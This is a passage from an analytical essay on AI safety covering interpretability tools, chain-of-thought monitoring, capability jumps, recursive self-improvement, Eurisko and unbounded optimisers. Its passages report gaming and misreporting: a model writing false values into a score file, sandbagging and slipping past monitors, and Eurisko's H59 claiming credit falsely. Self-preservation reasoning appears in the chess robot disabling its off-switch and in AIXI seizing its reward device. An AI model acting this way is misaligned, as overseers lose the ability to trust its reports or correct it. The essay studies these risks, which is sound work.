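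This simple predictor would be useless in practice. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total for 100 symbols. A practical learner has to store what it has learned to avoid repeating the search every time, and that stored knowledge can become very complicated. Wyeth makes this point about language models. The point is sound, but it differs from Legg's theorem, which is about how complex a predictor is before it has seen any data.

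A system that is complex in Legg's sense can still be well organised. No short program could print Wikipedia, and nobody could hold all of it in mind, but readers can find the article they want and understand it without reading the rest. A learned model of the world could in principle be organised like that.

Legg also proved that beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even when it does. He put that value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine, and concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental rather than mathematical.

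Wyeth doubts that a short starting program makes an AI safer. A complicated program that optimises the same thing might be about as safe, and a simple program doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell what the system is optimising. For instance, the loss function for training a language model to predict text fits on one line, but nobody can deduce from it what the trained model will pursue. He still hopes that a deeper understanding of intelligence would let people choose wisely what an AI optimises. One commenter agreed that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures, but added that understanding a machine often just means knowing how it will kill you.

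### Readable goals and unreadable knowledge

Supporters of designed AI can accept most of these arguments and still rely, as the Friendly AI plan did, on separating the system's knowledge from its goal and its procedure for choosing actions. On this view, the knowledge can be opaque as long as people can read the goal and the procedure.

AlphaGo comes close to this division. Nobody can fully explain how its networks evaluate a position, but people can read the search procedure, and the rules of Go define winning exactly.

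Goals outside games have to refer to concepts in the opaque part. Suppose a hospital's AI has the written goal of maximising the number of healthy patients. People find a concept in its learned model of the world that seems to fit and label it "healthy patient", but the concept represents a patient whose records list no illness. A plan that cures 80 of 100 patients scores 80, while a plan that falsifies all 100 records scores 100. The staff could read the goal and the rule for choosing the best plan and still miss the problem, because they trusted the label. Wentworth's argument therefore applies to this design too, though people would have far fewer labels to check if they could concentrate on the concepts the goal uses.

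Current language models don't have this division. To predict the next line of a story about a jealous husband, a model has to represent what he wants and how he would try to get it. Goals and ways of making decisions therefore enter the network as knowledge about people, stored in the same weights as its knowledge about tyres. Later training makes the model more likely to act like a helpful assistant than a jealous husband, but does so by adjusting weights throughout the network. Developers have no decision procedure they could detach and connect to a different model of the world, and larger networks have not developed a short decision rule that people can read.

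Some people hope to create the division afterwards by finding whatever serves as the network's values and replacing it with something readable. The replacement would have to use the network's own concepts. The network might lack the concepts people need, or its versions might differ slightly from people's, as in the hospital case. Researchers would also need much better tools for reading networks before they could try this.

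### Tools for reading networks

A network represents more concepts than it has units, so it stores many of them as patterns spread across several units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It approximates the first network's activity h as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a pattern and each f is its strength. Training lowers

‖h − Σfᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|

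The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of the activity, and the second penalises using many patterns at once.

Suppose two units represent three concepts, with "dog" as (1, 0), "rain" as (0, 1) and "tax" as (0.7, 0.7). Activity of (0.7, 0.7) could then mean tax at strength 1, or dog and rain at strength 0.7 each. The second term is λ for tax and 1.4λ for dog and rain, so the autoencoder assigns the activity to tax. This is usually right if few concepts are active at a time, but it is wrong if the text mentions a dog in the rain.

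In 2024, Anthropic researchers used the method to extract about 34 million patterns from one of the company's Claude models. One pattern represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But the method loses information. When OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's internal activity with an autoencoder's copy, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that simpler detectors, trained directly on labelled examples, were better at recognising harmful requests.

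Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, follows how patterns affect one another as a model answers a prompt. When the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, patterns for Texas became active before it answered Austin. Replacing those patterns with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse.

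A newer method looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change in the activity h at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

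Here t is a position in the text and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average J_ℓ is a matrix, which they use to turn activity into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix that the model already uses to turn its final layer into scores for words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular prompt. For example, if strengthening some activity raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt and 1 in another, the average effect is 2, but if it raises the score for "table" by 4 in one and lowers it by 4 in the other, the average effect is 0.

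Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model is disposed to output, even if it never does. In one test, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so separate parts of the network were using the same representation.

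The patterns found by the lens cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Much of its deliberate reasoning seems to pass through a small channel that nobody designed but that people can partly read.

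This is evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of Yudkowsky's complaint. It is weaker evidence against his claim that the concepts are alien, because the basic lens finds only concepts that match single entries in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that the lens's readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network.

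The channel also mixes goals with knowledge. It exists in a model trained only to predict text, and further training adds the assistant's reactions to it. If a user mentions taking a dose of medicine without realising it's dangerous, "WARNING" appears in the channel while the model is still processing the message, alongside the model's information about the medicine.

Anthropic has used the lens to look for misbehaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system that the file measured, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In a model trained to sabotage code, it showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary coding requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed an executive in a staged scenario that gave it the chance, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the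 patterns linked to being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

"Blackmail" also appeared in the lens while the unmodified model processed the executive's emails, although the model then behaved well. So a word there may show only that the model has detected a possibility, and a monitor that treated every such word as a plan would raise many false alarms.

The lens could also miss well-practised behaviour. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A harmful habit that training had made equally automatic might not show up in the lens.

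Outsiders can check some of this work because Anthropic released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. ARC, an alignment research group, wants to go further by using a model's internal structure to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically.

### Reading what models write

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the models' closest equivalent to the trail of rules and facts in the prescription program, and people or other models can monitor it for signs of a harmful plan.

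A model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate record of how it reached an answer. Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59 and found that one route estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Written reasoning is more informative on long problems, where the model may need to write down intermediate steps to reach the answer.

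A 2025 paper by researchers including several from OpenAI called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) said that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without OpenAI's internal monitors catching it. The model's documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack.

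OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. It found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags depended partly on written reasoning, a model that wrote less incriminating text would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

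Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes its bad thoughts harder to detect. Suppose honest work on a task earns a reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1, but a monitor cuts the reward to −1 whenever the model writes down its plan to cheat. Cheating without writing down the plan still earns 1, so training favours it over honest work. This can happen only if the model works out how to cheat without writing down its plan and tries it during training. The same problem could arise with the Jacobian lens if developers trained models to produce reassuring readings.

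New designs may let models write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its activity through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it produces a word. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were alarmed. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they weren't necessarily saying that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Pachocki said he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

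These developments weaken 1a3orn's comparison with brains. Synchronous matrices may be easier to read than spiking neurons, but developers can arrange the matrices in ways that leave less to read, and competition gives developers a reason to do so if the resulting systems are more capable.

### Reading a simulated brain

The operators of an emulation could read every simulated neuron and connection, but they wouldn't know the neural code, which is how patterns of activity relate to what they represent.

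The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986. They know what some of the neurons' activity means. For instance, activity in a pair called AVA goes with crawling backwards. But the map doesn't record how strongly each connection acts, and the neurons also influence one another through chemicals that travel outside the mapped connections. In 2023, researchers who stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time found that signals spread differently from what they had expected based on the map. A complete emulation, which nobody has yet achieved, would supply the missing measurements, but biologists would still have to work out what the activity of most neurons means.

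An experiment on a simulated computer chip shows that complete measurements of a system may not be enough to understand it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to an old processor running games such as Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. The researchers could record every transistor and disable any of them. The methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the processor worked. For example, each transistor performs a basic operation that many programs may use, yet disabling some transistors stopped one game and not the others. That result could wrongly suggest that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor".

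A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3 has weights. By Byrnes's measure, the number of unlabelled parts, an upload would therefore be the hardest of the three kinds of AGI to understand. The Jacobian lens would also be difficult to adapt to an upload, because spiking makes it hard to calculate the effects of small changes.

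One advantage of an upload over a neural network is that its concepts would be human ones, and it could explain in ordinary language what it wanted and why. Researchers could compare what it said with its neural activity and might eventually learn to recognise deception this way, though nobody can do so reliably with living brains. Until they could, people would have to judge an upload by what it said and did, much as they judge one another.

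## Whether abilities would jump suddenly

Behavioural tests show what a system was like when it was tested. If its abilities grow slowly, people can test it again before anything important changes. After a sudden jump, the old results may be useless. For example, a program that can't break into a data centre will pass a test of whether it does, even if it would break in if it had the skill.

Whether a jump in ability is sudden depends on how fast people can respond. Suppose a company's safeguards can contain any system with an ability score up to 100, and its newest system scores 80. If the score grows by 5% a month, the company has about four and a half months to build better safeguards. If the score doubles over a weekend, the company learns that its safeguards are too weak only after they have failed.

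A symbolic AI's abilities might jump suddenly if it rewrote its own code. An emulation could transform the world without the mind improving, because its owners could run thousands of fast copies. Neural networks can be improved in some of the same ways as symbolic code and copied as easily as an emulation.

### Rewriting compact code

The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*).

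A seed AI would start this process much earlier. LessWrong's *Seed AI* says it might have very little intelligence when it starts rewriting its code. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI's makers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI uses the old method in its own thinking, it can install the new one and be slightly better at the next problem.

Designed code makes it easier for an AI to improve itself. If programmers have given each part a known job, the AI can replace one part, such as the memory routine, without disturbing the rest, and the change takes effect in seconds. A single insight might also matter a great deal, as discovering how addition works would in *Artificial Addition*. A symbolic AGI project might produce unimpressive programs for years and then find the one idea it needed.

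In his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared two equations for ability y. If programmers improve the AI at a constant rate m, then dy/dt = m and ability rises in a straight line. If the AI improves itself at a rate proportional to its ability, then dy/dt = my and ability grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. He expected real self-improvement either to run out quickly or to explode, because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

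A slightly more general equation helps to show how exact the law has to be:

dy/dt = m·yᵏ

Here k measures how strongly extra ability speeds up further improvement. Starting from y = 1, with m = 1 per year, ability grows as follows:

| k | After 6 months | After 0.99 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 100 |

With k = 2 the formula reaches infinity after one year, so in practice some other limit would slow growth before then. But every value of k from 0 to 1 gives growth that neither stops nor reaches infinity in a finite time, so steady growth doesn't require much of a coincidence. Yudkowsky also expected occasional insights that greatly increase an AI's power to improve itself, which a smooth formula leaves out. Nobody has measured k for a seed AI, because nobody has built one.

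Some self-improvement runs out quickly. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop gaining, with a total improvement of around 24%. The compiler gets faster at finding the same optimisations but never finds new kinds. Yampolskiy reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that gets better at improving itself, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

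### Eurisko

In *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), Douglas Lenat, who later led Cyc, described one of the most serious attempts to build such a system. His program, Eurisko, was designed to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, including rules about how to find rules. It stored its heuristics in the same format as the concepts it studied, so one heuristic could work on another.

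Eurisko once tried to generalise a useful heuristic by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version passed a quick relevance check much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which forbade that replacement in a heuristic's conditions, became a permanent part of the program, a case of recursive self-improvement on a very small scale.

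Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat's team entered 146 concepts by hand, and Eurisko then used over a thousand hours of computer time to search for designs. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The other players had not seen an earlier, weaker Eurisko fleet that could have warned them. The organisers changed the rules, and another Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

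The program did much worse at rewriting itself. Lenat let it modify its control code, but its changes always produced bugs, which he blamed partly on its poor understanding of programming. It also edited other parts of its code, replacing one equality test with a faster, stricter one or the reverse. Most of these edits were useless or harmful, but a few were improvements. Lenat compared a large program to thousands of pieces in unstable balance, which almost any random change will upset.

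Eurisko succeeded at programming only when it changed functions that Lenat had broken into small labelled pieces, each with a known purpose and format. Haase (1987) similarly concluded in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program needs a notation whose form closely matches its meaning. Both findings support the claim that well-organised code is easier to improve. But although Eurisko was entirely symbolic, its makers still had to do most of the organising.

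Another problem came from a heuristic labelled H59, which quickly earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko's rules could alter any safeguard Lenat wrote, so he finally added a small layer of code they could not change. A self-improving system can raise its own score by taking false credit, without becoming more capable. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but it also makes the score a bad guide to the system's abilities.

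In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) asked why learning programs don't keep going until they are generally intelligent. He answered that people mostly learn things close to what they already know, and that Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. Cyc was meant to supply the missing knowledge. It had about half a million entries in 1989, and Lenat expected it to have a hundred times as many by the end of 1994 and then start to learn mostly by itself. People kept adding knowledge to Cyc by hand for decades.

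If Lenat was right that the bottleneck was lack of knowledge, rewriting code is a poor substitute for it, and a symbolic AGI would probably improve slowly. But a seed AI built today would not need people to type in facts. It could get them from the internet, or from a language model already trained on internet text. Lack of knowledge could therefore be a much weaker limit now than it was for Eurisko in 1983, and a new system that learned well from text might improve far more abruptly than Eurisko did.

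### Rewriting a neural network

In 2023 a LessWrong writer argued that neural networks had made the seed AI story largely irrelevant. A seed AI must understand its code and be able to rewrite it, but nobody designed a network's weights, and they don't divide into parts with separate functions. An AI looking at its own weights would struggle to find a faulty memory routine to replace. It could train a better successor, but that might cost tens of millions to billions of dollars. Each round of improvement would take much more time and money than editing a program.

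The writer also expected diminishing returns from computing power, because the work needed for many problems grows faster than the problems do. If solving a problem of size n takes n³ steps, ten times as much computing power allows problems only about 2.15 times as large. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same increase adds about 3.3 to n. Better algorithms can help, but no algorithm can take fewer steps than the problem requires. The writer concluded that going from roughly human ability to far beyond it would take years and perhaps decades, and that people who had expected an intelligence explosion because of seed AI should now consider one much less likely.

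One reply was that a network's weights are more like a compiled program, which a computer runs and people rarely edit, than like source code. The source code is the set of programs that define the network, gather its data, train it and put it to use. An AI that can write software can improve all of these without understanding the weights.

Another commenter questioned the limits on algorithms. People are very bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads, but they have written programs that solve them enormously faster, even though the puzzles are probably still exponentially hard. Knowing a limit on how performance grows with problem size therefore doesn't help much in predicting how far an AI could get beyond people before the limit mattered. Human brains also learn from far less data than current networks and use much less energy, so networks probably have a lot of room to improve.

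The argument about cost was stronger. One commenter who thought networks could design their successors estimated that each serious attempt would cost at least $2 million to train and that finding a good design would take several thousand attempts. At that price, 3,000 attempts would cost at least $6 billion. The supply of money and computers would then limit the speed of progress, giving rivals time to catch up. An AI with goals of its own might also hesitate to train a successor that might not share them.

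Compact code can jump in ability after one good edit, while a neural network usually needs a new training run for each large improvement. This is a safety advantage for networks as long as most of the improvement has to come from training, since changes to the software around a network take far fewer resources.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Training a larger network might also produce a jump without any self-improvement. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called abilities emergent if larger models have them and smaller ones don't. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right on a set of simple arithmetic problems, but accuracy rose sharply at around 13 billion weights. Nobody could have predicted this rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' accuracy.

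Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. The model's score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting a digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
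| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an arithmetic test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model's score can stay near zero and then shoot up even though the model is getting steadily better at individual digits. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, GPT-3's performance rose smoothly instead of suddenly. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

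All-or-nothing scoring explained many of the jumps, but they could still be harmful because some real tasks are all-or-nothing too. A ten-step cyberattack, for example, may fail completely if the attacker gets one step wrong. Testers should therefore measure success on each step as well as on the whole task. If success on single steps rises from 50% to 80%, they can predict that the full attack will soon become feasible, even though it still nearly always fails.

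### Which emulation technology arrives last

An emulation needs a scan, a model of how neurons work and enough computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap noted that the order in which these arrive affects how sudden the change will be.

If computing power is the last requirement for whole-brain emulation to be met, people will get plenty of warning. Researchers will be able to emulate simple animals first, then mice, then monkeys, and anyone can estimate when emulating a human brain will become affordable. The first human emulation might run slowly on one of the world's largest computers, so it could not immediately do the work of thousands of people.

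If neuroscience is the last part of whole-brain emulation to be worked out, computers may by then be far more powerful than an emulation needs. Suppose a computer that could run one human brain at normal speed becomes affordable 20 years before researchers work out how to model neurons. If the price of computing halves every two years, it halves ten times in that period, so the same money then buys 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much computing. The team that makes the discovery could go from having no working emulation to running a thousand. *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) makes the general argument that an abrupt change is more likely when software is the last missing piece, because the hardware to run it already exists.

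If brain scanning is the last technology to be ready, abilities would increase in a way that is somewhere between gradual and sudden. Scanning a whole brain takes many microscopes running for a long time, so other people could probably notice the project before it finished. But the computers and neuron models would already exist, so one successful scan might be enough to run thousands of copies.

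In a later paper, *Monte Carlo Model of Brain Emulation Development* (2014), Sandberg gave each uncertain quantity a range of possible values and sampled many combinations. Among the cases where emulation arrived, the median date was about 2059, and the middle half fell between about 2047 and 2074. At the assumed rate of price decline, computing would become more than 10,000 times cheaper between 2047 and 2074. The size of any jump therefore depends heavily on when emulation arrives, which nobody can estimate to within a decade.

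### Copies and speed

A thousand copies of one researcher, each thinking 100 times as fast as a biological brain, would do

1,000 × 100 = 100,000

person-years of work in a year. A laboratory with a thousand biological researchers would need a century to match them. None of the copies would have to be any cleverer than the original.

The computers would have to do as much work as 100,000 emulations running at normal speed. Suppose computing power is the last requirement to be met, and one emulation is barely affordable at first. If the price of computing then halves every two years, it would take about 33 years before the same money could buy enough for all that work. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up a whole project by the same factor. If a tenth of a project is spent waiting for physical experiments, thinking 100 times as fast completes it only about nine times as fast.

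Neural networks create a similar overhang, so this kind of jump is not unique to emulation. The computers used to train an AGI would already be available to run copies of it. Training a network on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the network on it. Suppose a company trains a network on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, in 90 days. The same computers could then process 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, enough for nearly 580,000 copies running continuously at ten tokens a second each. The real number would be lower because chips run less efficiently when they generate text, but it would still be very large.

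Robin Hanson expects a more gradual transition. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that most progress comes from many small innovations that firms trade and copy. He argued that no team improves its own tools fast enough to outpace the world economy, and he saw little reason to expect an AI project to be an exception. Early emulations would be expensive and replace only a few highly paid workers. As costs fell, firms would use them for more jobs, and competitors would build their own.

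Eurisko's need for knowledge fits Hanson's view, since a system that depends on millions of facts and skills gains little from one clever edit. But Hanson mainly uses "gradual" to mean that nobody gets far ahead. *The Age of Em* suggests that an economy of uploads might double about once a month, making it about 4,000 times larger after a year. That growth would seem sudden to a government that takes a year to write a safety rule, even if every firm moved at the same pace.

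### The record up to September 2026

Only neural networks have a long enough record to check for sudden jumps. Their progress sped up once and has since been fairly steady. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. An Epoch analysis with data up to 1 September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

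On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, scores rose sharply within about six months. In this benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation (no relation to the alignment group ARC), an AI has to work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games that people can solve. The best of the leading models scored 0.50% around the benchmark's release in March 2026, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% for Astra on the standard setup, which is the fair comparison with earlier models.

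Converting the scores to odds, the ratio of success to failure, makes these records easier to reconcile. The three scores become odds of about 0.005, 0.43 and 1.68. The odds roughly tripled each month from March to July, then nearly quadrupled in the six weeks between the results of 24 July and 3 September, a slightly slower pace. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a law, but they fit steady progress through the steep middle of a test, much as in the arithmetic example, and don't require a sudden leap in general ability.

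For safety, though, the steep part may be what matters. In March, someone who saw only scores near zero could reasonably have concluded that AI was years away from learning unfamiliar games. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026 (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*), and in September it named Astra its first model at the higher "Critical" level (*Path to Astra*). A company's general index can rise steadily while one dangerous skill goes from negligible to serious between two releases.

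Changing the software around a model can also make a large difference immediately. Astra scored 99.9% with the same weights when ARC Prize tested it in a different setup, which included OpenAI's methods for managing what the model keeps in its context. This supports the reply that an AI could gain a great deal by rewriting the ordinary code around it. It also suggests that a safety test of a model with one set of tools may be a poor guide to the same model with another.

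### Using AI to speed up AI research

In 2026 AI companies began to pursue recursive self-improvement openly. The AI magazine Foom reported on a workshop on the subject planned for April at a leading machine-learning conference, where the organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, called the work "completely wild and crazy" and thought the field was treating it like an obscure maths problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could emphasise safety more but said the research was still at an early stage.

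Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which is a reason to treat them with caution. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing" as well as sincere belief in the company's account of its productivity, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

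Even if the figures are right, leading a quarter of the work speeds up the whole by less than people might think. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. With f at 26%, that is 1.35 times. At 80% it is 5 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. Most of the acceleration would come near the end, when the last human tasks disappear, so a long period of modest gains is weak evidence against a later jump. Computers could still hold research back, since AI researchers also have to wait for training runs.

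Independent evidence suggests that the last tasks are hard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. In September OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks lasting a few days, though Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully had needed human intervention. According to a paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame covered the same month, however, some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

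These developments suggest the 2023 argument was half right. It was right that networks would not improve by reading and editing their own weights, and right so far that training costs would keep progress from exploding. Epoch's index shows no clear acceleration during the months when Claude's reported share of research rose quickly, although research done in August can hardly have affected models released by early September. But the claim that recursive self-improvement would matter little for neural networks now looks wrong. Companies are building a self-improvement loop through training code, experiments and tools, and that loop could speed up even if no AI ever understands its own weights.

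The loop may also lead away from neural networks. One commenter on the 2023 post thought symbolic AI had stalled because people lack the memory and time to work out a formal account of intelligence, and that a capable enough AI might succeed. Another suggested that even if the first AGI is a neural network, a later one may not be. The post's author thought this would happen too late to matter, but based this only on intuition. If an automated researcher did find a compact, general learning program, that program could be rewritten quickly and easily, which is what made seed AI seem dangerous, and data centres full of computers would be ready to run it.

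## Whether the system would pursue its goal without limit

A sudden gain in ability would be most dangerous in a system that used all of it to push one score higher. An unbounded optimiser is a system that searches for the action with the highest expected score, with no limit on how far it pushes. It chooses

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o|a) · U(o)

where P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes action a, and U(o) is the score of that outcome. The formula has no term for effort or side effects, and no point at which a result is good enough.

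In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, gives the example of a machine told to make money on the stock market. If the machine's utility function counts only money, a plan that earns €1,000,001 and crashes the market scores higher than one that earns €1,000,000 and harms nobody.

Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so in practice the score U that the system gives a plan will be slightly wrong. Let U = V + e, where V is the plan's real value and e is the error. If e is small for ordinary plans, U ranks them well. But a search for the highest U favors large errors as much as real value, and a wide enough search will find the rare plan where e is enormous.

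Small systems already maximize the score they are given at the expense of what their designers wanted. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases. A program playing a boat-racing game went round in a small circle collecting the same bonus and never finished the race. Simulated creatures meant to evolve fast walking grew long legs and fell over, which also gave them a high speed. Others got free energy from errors in the simulated physics.

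### AIXI

The purest example of an unbounded optimiser is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Like the program described earlier that sought a high score on an indestructible box, it treats every program that fits its experience as a hypothesis about the world and favours the shorter ones. In simplified form, it chooses

a* = argmaxₐ Σₕ 2^(−ℓ(h)) · Rₕ(a)

where ℓ(h) is the length of hypothesis h, and Rₕ(a) is the total reward that h predicts, up to some fixed date, if AIXI takes action a and picks its later actions by the same rule. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every program, but it is a precise model of what perfect score-seeking would mean. If the likeliest hypotheses predict that seizing the device that delivers rewards would produce the most reward, AIXI seizes the device. What its builders wanted the rewards to stand for appears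 nowhere in the formula.

Whether AIXI would resist being switched off depends on the range of its rewards, according to *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which treats death as equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is as bad as the worst possible future and AIXI avoids it, but if they run from −1 to 0, death is as good as the best possible future and AIXI seeks it. An agent that could not die would behave the same way with either range.

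### Seeking resources and resisting shutdown

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a harmless goal would lead a capable system to protect itself and gather resources. In the abstract of his best-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he calls these tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing robot.

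Suppose the robot's score is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 1,000 a year for the next ten years. If there is a 5% chance that its owners will switch it off tonight, that risk lowers its expected total by 500 wins. Disabling the switch would take an hour and lose it perhaps one win, so even if the robot has no fear of death or dislike of people, disabling the switch gives it a higher expected score. The same kind of calculation favours the robot copying itself to other machines and taking over more computers.

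Omohundro expected self-improvement to push every design, whether made of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, towards maximising an expected score. Someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, could spend a fortune travelling in circles. A system that examined its own design would try to remove such inconsistencies, and economists have proved that a fully consistent agent behaves as if it maximises some expected score. The system would also protect its goal from change, because a future version with a different goal would do badly when judged by the present goal.

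The argument is weakest where it infers unlimited goals from consistent preferences. A machine that wants to make one cup of tea and then stop has consistent preferences. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that not all goals lead a system to seek resources, and that high intelligence doesn't imply a broad goal. He proposes building general AI as a collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, each with a bounded task. He accepts that these services could still be dangerous, and that people could use them to build the kind of agent Omohundro feared.

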